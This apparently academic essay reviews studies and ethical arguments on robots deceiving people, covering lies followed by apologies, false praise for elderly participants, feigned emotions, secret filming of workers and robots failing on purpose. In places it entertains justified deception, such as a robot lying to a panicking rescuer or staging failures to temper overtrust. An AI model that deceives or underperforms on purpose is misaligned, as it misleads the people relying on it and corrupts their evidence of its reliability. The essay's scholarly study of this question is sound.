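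In "Promises and Lies" (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow came closer to separating the effect of a lie from that of a bad act alone. People repeatedly decided whether to pass money to a partner who at first treated them unfairly. A run of fair behaviour restored their trust unless the partner had also deceived them. In that case, their trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same fair behaviour. A promise to change sped up recovery, but less so after deception.

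The promise's weaker effect fits the idea that a liar's words lose value, but it fits an inferred motive equally well, since people who think their partner is out to exploit them will also discount a promise. "Never" here means within one laboratory session, so we don't know what months of honest behaviour might achieve. The partners were also presented as people, whose character persists from day to day. A robot can get new software overnight, and a rescuer who believes that the new version is honest could reasonably start afresh. She would have to rely on someone's assurance that it is honest, preferably from a source other than the robot.

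### A robot that broke its promise

In *I Don’t Believe You* (2019), Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati had 82 people each play ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. Players occasionally received a bonus, which they could use either to score points or to immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, the robot promised not to immobilise the participant, but it broke that promise during the round. With some participants it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the act look like a mistake, and with others it cheered. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

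In the next round the participant received a bonus. Immobilising the robot earned about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the other option, so people who chose it gave up points. Many of them said they wanted to get even.

| How the act looked, and what the robot did next | Immobilised the robot at the first chance | Trust at the end (1 to 7) | Agreed that the robot had lied (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
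| Mistake, apologised | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Mistake, denied it | 29% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Deliberate, apologised | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Deliberate, denied it | 60% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

The two approximate figures were calculated from the other published averages. Among people who heard an apology, those who thought the robot had acted deliberately trusted it less than those who thought it had made a mistake (*p* = .042). The promise and the harm were the same, so this is some evidence that people forgive a robot's mistake more readily than a deliberate breach. The evidence is not strong, because the difference was only just statistically significant and did not appear among people who heard a denial.

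The trust ratings follow the pattern that Kim and colleagues found with the accountant. After an apparent mistake, an apology led to clearly more trust than a denial (*p* = .007). After a deliberate act, a denial led to slightly more trust than an apology, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People's behaviour did not match these ratings, however, as they were most likely to retaliate against the robot that had cheered and then denied everything. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate reaction, while the questionnaire at the end recorded a calmer judgement.

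People were also surprisingly lenient about the denial. They agreed more strongly that the robot had lied when it apologised for deliberately immobilising someone (6.50) than when it denied pressing the button (5.05), even though the denial was an obvious lie from a robot that had just cheered at what it did. The apology included the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did", which may have drawn attention to the broken promise.

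The retaliation soon faded. When the robot's act had looked deliberate, 45% of people immobilised it at the first chance. The published averages imply that only about 19% did so on the two later occasions, compared with about 21% after an apparent mistake. People may have forgiven the robot, or they may have taken revenge once and gone back to scoring points. Nobody had to decide whether to rely on another promise from the robot, which would have been a better test of whether trust had recovered. Trust before the broken promise is also unknown, so the final trust scores don't show how much anyone lost.

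A quarter of the participants said they had promised the robot in return that they would not immobilise it. Of these 20 people, 90% never immobilised it, even after it broke its own promise, compared with 52% of the rest. They also trusted the robot more at the end than the others did. Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been more trusting people to begin with, which is plausible because participants chose for themselves whether to make a promise.

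### When the best apology hides the lie

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied a lie told in an emergency. They had 341 people take part online and 20 in person. In a driving simulation, each participant had to rush a friend to hospital, and the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the car's robotic assistant told them that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police. The robot then gave one of five replies to the question of why it had given them false information:

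- A plain apology for deceiving them.
- An emotional apology for deceiving them, with a plea for forgiveness.
- An apology with a reason, namely that it had lied because it thought they might drive recklessly in their state of mind.
- "I am sorry", with no mention of deception.
- No apology, only a statement that they had arrived.

Participants rated their trust before the drive and after the reply. None of the replies fully restored it. The bare "I am sorry" repaired trust best, and among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that gave a reason did best. The online group had about 68 people for each reply, enough to detect fairly large differences. The 20 people who took part in person were too few to compare the replies, but nine of them kept to the limit, which showed that the lie could work.

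All the participants received the same false warning and reached the same hospital. Those who heard only "I am sorry" could assume that the robot's sensors had made a mistake, while those who heard an admission knew that the robot had lied. Comparing the two groups' trust is therefore close to comparing a lie directly with a mistake, and the lie reduced trust more. The comparison isn't perfect, because the word "deceiving" might lower ratings by itself, as the confession in the shooting game may have done.

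The reply that gave a reason fits the idea that motive matters. The robot presented its lie as an attempt to keep the driver safe, which is easier to forgive than a lie told to benefit itself or its manufacturer. But people's only evidence of that motive was the word of a robot that had just admitted to lying.

If an apology works best when it hides the lie, the extra trust depends on a false belief. Suppose the battery robot lies about a pack, then apologises without saying why its report was wrong. The rescuer assumes that there was a fault and that someone will fix it, so she goes back to relying on "ready". If the robot admitted the lie, she would give it a lower trust rating, but that rating would more accurately reflect how reliable the robot is, and she would know to test the packs.

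A designer who compared apologies only by how much trust they restored would therefore choose the one that conceals the most. Its advantage would last only until someone found out what it concealed. Rogers and colleagues collected trust ratings soon after the reply, so the ratings don't show what would happen if a driver learned a week later that the "mistake" had been a lie. In the accountant study, once there was proof of what people had done, those who had denied it fared worse than those who had apologised. A bare apology isn't a denial, but a driver who discovered what it left out would have a second deception to forgive.

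### When people only suspect deception

Trust can fall without any lie. Liu and colleagues tested their car display with 24 licensed drivers, all in their twenties, in a virtual-reality simulator. The drivers turned left across the path of an automated car. A red arrow on the display signalled that the car would go first, and a green one that it would give way. Drivers made the turn without the display, with a display that was always truthful, and with one that could give a false signal when the model favoured it. The researchers told 12 drivers nothing about deception and warned the other 12 that the display might show false information. Afterwards, drivers rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10.

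| | Display always truthful | Display sometimes false |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers not warned | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Drivers warned | 5.17 | 4.58 |

The warning lowered trust by about three points even when every signal was true. Actual deception made little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to notice when the other vehicle is deceiving them. But if false signals were as rare in the simulator as in the Shanghai encounters, many drivers may never have seen one.

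Warned drivers and the automated car together also took longer to clear the junction than when drivers had not been warned, and longer than with no display. They did not become less safe, and with the truthful display, warned drivers left a longer gap between the vehicles than unwarned drivers did. They seem to have treated the truthful signals with caution and lost time as a result, much as the suspicious rescuer loses time by testing good batteries.

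The researchers did not tell the warned drivers how often the display might be wrong, so the drivers had to guess, and they may have guessed far too high. If false signals were spread evenly and made up 8.3% of the total, a driver who needed 80% reliability could still follow the display. An experimenter could separate the effect of dishonesty from the effect of the error rate by telling two groups the same true rate, but describing the false signals as deliberate to one group and as a technical fault to the other. If the group told about deception trusted the display less, the difference would be due to the dishonesty.

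## Should a robot ever deceive the people it works with?

Drivers in Liu and colleagues' simulator trusted the car's display less after a warning that it might be false, even when every signal was true. If a team lets its robot deceive people for good reasons, its members could likewise trust the robot less, because they would have to wonder about its honest reports too. The deception would be justified only if it achieved something that outweighed this loss of trust and that an honest robot could not achieve.

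### Deceiving people for their own good

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016), Shim and Arkin argue that robots should deceive people only for the benefit of the person deceived. They point out that people often deceive each other for this reason. Doctors give placebos, and a German nursing home put up a fake bus stop to protect residents with Alzheimer's who wander off to catch a bus home. Human rescuers sometimes play down how badly victims are hurt, because a frightened victim is harder to help.

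To test the idea, researchers recruited 34 people aged 58 to 95, who sorted pills into weekly organisers while a recording read out strings of letters. The recording asked ten times, at random moments, for the third letter from the end. In one round, a small humanoid robot reacted to each answer with a happy or a disappointed gesture. It always reacted truthfully with half of the participants, but with the rest it celebrated some wrong answers, about two per person, once they had made more than two mistakes.

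The deceived participants reported less frustration (p = .044), less time pressure (p = .009) and less effort (p = .006), but they got 5.3 questions out of ten right, against 6.6 in the honest group. Shim and Arkin report that this gap was not significant (p = 0.5), although the spread of scores they publish for each group suggests it was. Shim and Arkin take the lower ratings as a sign of engagement, but participants may have reported less effort because they were trying less hard.

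The experiment also did not test an honest alternative to false praise. The deceived group saw fewer disappointed gestures, which may be enough to explain why they felt less frustrated. A robot that made no gesture after a mistake would have spared them those gestures without telling them anything false.

### When another norm matters more than honesty

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell make a broader case in "White Lies on Silver Tongues" (2017). As Danaher summarises it, conversations have standing norms, the expectations that speakers normally share, and the most common one is telling the truth. A speaker deceives by breaking a standing norm to serve another end. Isaac and Bridewell think this is acceptable if the end is more important than the norm, and they count keeping social life running smoothly as one such end. A Gizmodo interview about their work gives the example of someone who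 feigns interest in a colleague's sports team, where the interest in the colleague matters more than the truth of the claim.

Danaher illustrates justified lying with someone who lies to the Nazi authorities to protect Jews hiding in the basement. Almost everyone would approve, but the liar deceives an enemy to protect people who depend on the lie, so the example gives no reason to deceive a partner.

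White lies to partners are usually harmless, but Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that even these have a downside. If someone always praises their partner's outfits, the partner still trusts them in general but can't rely on them when an honest opinion on an outfit is needed. Similarly, if a robot tells a tired rescuer that every knot she ties looks sound, to keep her spirits up, she loses a second check on her ropes.

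Isaac and Bridewell could reply that a robot should tell white lies only about matters where nobody needs its judgement. That would allow white lies in small talk about sport but rule out false praise for knots. This limit is sensible, but the robot would need to know which remarks its partner might later act on.

### Harm to people and harm to trust

Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects, so they don't accept good intentions as an excuse. One danger is that people who believe a robot cares about them may neglect their friends, or confide in a machine that passes on what they say. People may also overestimate what a robot understands and rely on it for decisions it cannot make. For example, a robot minding a child might not be able to tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster.

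Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some illusions are harmless fun and that others help people, as when the robot seal Paro improves the health and well-being of vulnerable users. They would therefore also have to accept Shim and Arkin's false praise if it did people good. The two sides disagree less about principle than about who has to prove the benefit. Sharkey and Sharkey want manufacturers to prove it, as drug companies must, and would ban robots from sensitive uses such as the care of young children until they do. Evidence from a single session that people were less frustrated but remembered no better would probably not be enough.

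A defender of helpful deception could answer that the evidence of harm is no stronger. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that their worst fears, about children who spend long periods in the care of robots, are speculative, because testing them would be unethical. Keeping a comforting robot from a lonely person also does harm. That reply is reasonable for Paro, but much weaker for a robot whose false reports could get someone killed.

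Sætra is concerned about how deception affects people who never meet the robot. He expects people deceived by a robot to become less trusting of other people as well as machines. He suggests that, over a much longer period, a society in which trusting people keep losing out will come to favour distrust. He doubts that the industry will prevent this by itself, because designers have many incentives to make deceptive robots.

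The first step has some support. In the gambling experiment by Heimann Saadon and colleagues, people whom one robot had misled thought worse of robots in general, at least for a while. That distrust will also spread to relations between people is a prediction, and Sætra himself calls for research on it. People might learn to distrust only robots, just as they discount advertisements without doubting their friends. If they had trusted robots too much, some distrust would be an improvement. Researchers could test the prediction on a small scale by measuring how much colleagues trust each other before and after they learn that their robot has lied. They could then compare these colleagues with others whose robot has only broken down.

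### Pretended feelings and hidden cameras

Danaher's position depends on the kind of deception. He is lenient about robots that display emotions. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people have to judge them by outward behaviour, and he thinks they should judge robots the same way. On this view, a robot that acts sad when it delivers bad news is usually not deceiving anyone. He is much stricter about hidden state deception, such as when the stockroom robot secretly films a worker, and calls it betrayal.

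Sætra objects that faking one state always hides another. A robot that groans under a heavy load hides that it cannot feel pain, and one that holds its chin as if puzzled hides that it had the answer at once. Danaher could reply that a hidden camera exposes the worker to harm, whereas a hidden lack of sadness usually does not. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it depends on what the deception is used for, and a feigned feeling can also be misused. For example, a robot could groan so that someone else has to carry the load.

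Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, gives another reason for leniency: people usually know that the robot is a machine. She describes a social robot as a product on which its user projects a fictional character. The owner of a Paro can call it Snowy and enjoy its affection without forgetting what it is. Sweeney argues that trust in Snowy depends on the product doing what its makers advertise and nothing more. An owner who read that Paros recorded conversations and sold them to a marketing company would probably stop trusting Snowy, even if it behaved as before.

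Not everyone can switch between seeing a robot as a character and seeing it as a product. Sharkey and Sharkey describe people with dementia who took a doll for a real baby and were willing to give up their own beds for it. Sætra adds that people respond emotionally to a lifelike machine even when they know it is a machine.

A small field study supports both Sweeney and Sætra. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) had the humanoid robot Pepper talk to residents of two retirement villages about the wonders of the world. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90 completed eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. Ten of them met a neutral Pepper in half the sessions and an expressive one in the other half, while the other four met only the neutral one. The expressive Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch when it was supposed to be happy, and lowered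 its head when it was supposed to be sad.

Among the ten people who met both versions, the robot's display of emotion made no significant difference to how they saw it, whether they accepted it or how attached they became. Two people did become highly attached, and both had met the expressive Pepper. Afterwards, these two and a third person said that the robot had been deceptive and that they found this acceptable. They seem to have gone along with a fiction, as Sweeney would expect, but seeing through it did not stop the two from becoming attached. However, they gave this opinion only after the researchers had explained emotional deception to them, so they may not have thought of the robot as deceptive during the sessions.

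These two people rated their trust in Pepper at 3.75 out of 5 on average, while the five least attached rated it at 2.75. Two people are far too few to establish a link between attachment and trust, but if it held in larger groups, people could trust a charming robot more than its work justified. The study also provides little evidence about the people critics worry about most. Van Maris and colleagues deliberately kept the emotions mild, and they excluded two people who had scored low on a test of memory and reasoning.

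### What people say they would accept

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people online for their opinion of a deceptive robot. Each person read one of three scenarios:

- External state deception: Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks a care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, and the robot says he will be home soon.
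- Superficial state deception: a robot helping Anita to carry a couch in a shop says that it will be sore tomorrow. She tells it to stop and asks another worker to help.
- Hidden state deception: a robot housekeeper in a holiday home secretly films a guest called Alex while it cleans.

| Scenario | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Called the robot deceptive | Offered a common justification | Named another deceiver |
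|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 23 | 55% | 58% | about 22% |
| Feigned soreness | −39 | 55% | 27% | about 25% |
| Secret filming | −75 | 73% | 24% | 80% |

People judged the lie and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive but, on average, approved only of the lie. Most of those who justified it said that it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. Opinions varied a good deal, though. Approval of the lie averaged 23 points with a standard deviation of 59, so some people must have disapproved.

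Most people blamed someone besides the robot for the secret filming, usually the owner or manager of the holiday home. This fits Sætra's view that a robot is only a tool for human deception. In the other two scenarios, most people named no other deceiver, although somebody must have programmed those robots too. People may have blamed the owner in the filming scenario because it was easy to see how he could gain from the video.

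The results can't show that people object to hidden state deception as such, because each kind of deception appeared in only one scenario. Alex might object to a camera in the living room even if the robot announced it. Maria's illness makes the truth unusually cruel and hard to remember, and the robot's complaints left a third worker to carry a couch. If the robot had faked soreness to make Anita take a break she needed, people might have approved.

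The participants were also judging deception of someone else. The older adults in Shim and Arkin's experiment, half of whom had received false feedback themselves, were close to undecided. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information if it helps people 3.24 on average, and the statement that it should always be honest 3.0. They were slightly more accepting of deception when the question named a particular setting.

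### Rules on disclosure

Existing guidance focuses on whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a principle from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder. Under this principle, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be made transparent". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

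These rules do little for a robot's teammates, who can usually see that it is a robot. They need to know what it records, who receives the recordings and whether it ever reports something other than what it detects. The AI Act also bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover a lie that led a rescuer into a room full of gas, but probably not a white lie.

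IEEE standard 7001 calls for autonomous systems to be transparent, as Rosero and colleagues note. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a pilot project for a quality mark that would rate robots on eight principles, including privacy and transparency, and suggest that it also cover the risks of deception. They doubt that having a robot keep reminding people it is a machine would help, because the reminders might not prevent attachment and could spoil the comfort that a robot pet gives.

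### Three cases from a team

Shim and Arkin's argument for deception is strongest when a rescue robot understates danger to a trapped victim. He can do little about a serious injury except stay calm, and he will probably never need to trust the robot again. But a victim who believes that his broken leg is only bruised may try to stand on it. The robot could instead tell him truthfully that help is on its way and that he should keep the leg still.

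The rescuer is in a different position because she has a decision to make. Suppose the robot puts the chance of gas in a room at 30% and tells her it is 5%. If she would have refused to enter at 30%, the robot has exposed her to a risk she did not accept. If she would have gone in anyway, the lie was unnecessary, and she may leave her breathing apparatus behind because of it. Isaac and Bridewell might say that saving the people inside matters more than honesty, but the robot can tell her about those people as well as the gas and let her weigh the two.

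The hardest case is a rescuer who is panicking and would run somewhere more dangerous if she knew the truth. A lie might save her, but only if the robot can reliably tell panic from a sound decision to leave. Her team could at least decide in advance whether it wants the robot to lie in that situation.

Hidden monitoring of workers is much harder to justify. It usually benefits the employer, so it fails Shim and Arkin's test. Danaher would call it betrayal, and Sweeney would say it destroys the basis for trusting the robot. The best argument for it is that people behave differently when they know about a camera, so an employer who wants to prevent back injuries may learn more by filming in secret. A few of Rosero and colleagues' participants also justified the filming as a way to deter or record crime. But the employer could tell workers that the robot films them, and why, without saying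 when. Most people would probably forget about the camera after a few weeks and lift as they usually do.

Disclosure also has to reach the people it concerns. Rosero and colleagues describe an MIT Technology Review report on Roomba robot vacuum cleaners that the manufacturer, iRobot, was using to test new software in people's homes. The machines captured images of children and of someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images to train future software, and some of the images ended up on social media. iRobot said the people had agreed to the recording in their user agreements. A worker who has signed a similar document may be just as surprised by what a robot records, and a visitor to her workplace will not have signed anything.

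The third case is a robot that fails on purpose because its partner trusts it too much. The robot conceals an ability, which Danaher treats as the worst kind of deception, but it does so to protect the person it deceives, as Shim and Arkin require. The partner's safety seems the better guide here. But as in the table-clearing example, the robot should fail on purpose only if the partner would ignore an honest warning.

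Deliberate failures also make the evidence a human teammate uses to judge the robot less reliable. Suppose the robot drops 4 objects in 100 by accident and another 4 on purpose. If the teammate doesn't know about the staged drops, she will come to expect 8 drops in 100, and trust that was too high may end up too low. If she finds out, she can no longer tell whether any particular drop reflects the robot's ability.

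The team could reduce the problem by agreeing to staged failures beforehand, as people agree to fire drills without knowing the date. Nobody would then have grounds to feel betrayed, and the robot could reveal after each exercise which failures it had staged, so that its teammates could leave them out of their estimates of its reliability. Before then, they might mistake a real fault for a staged one.
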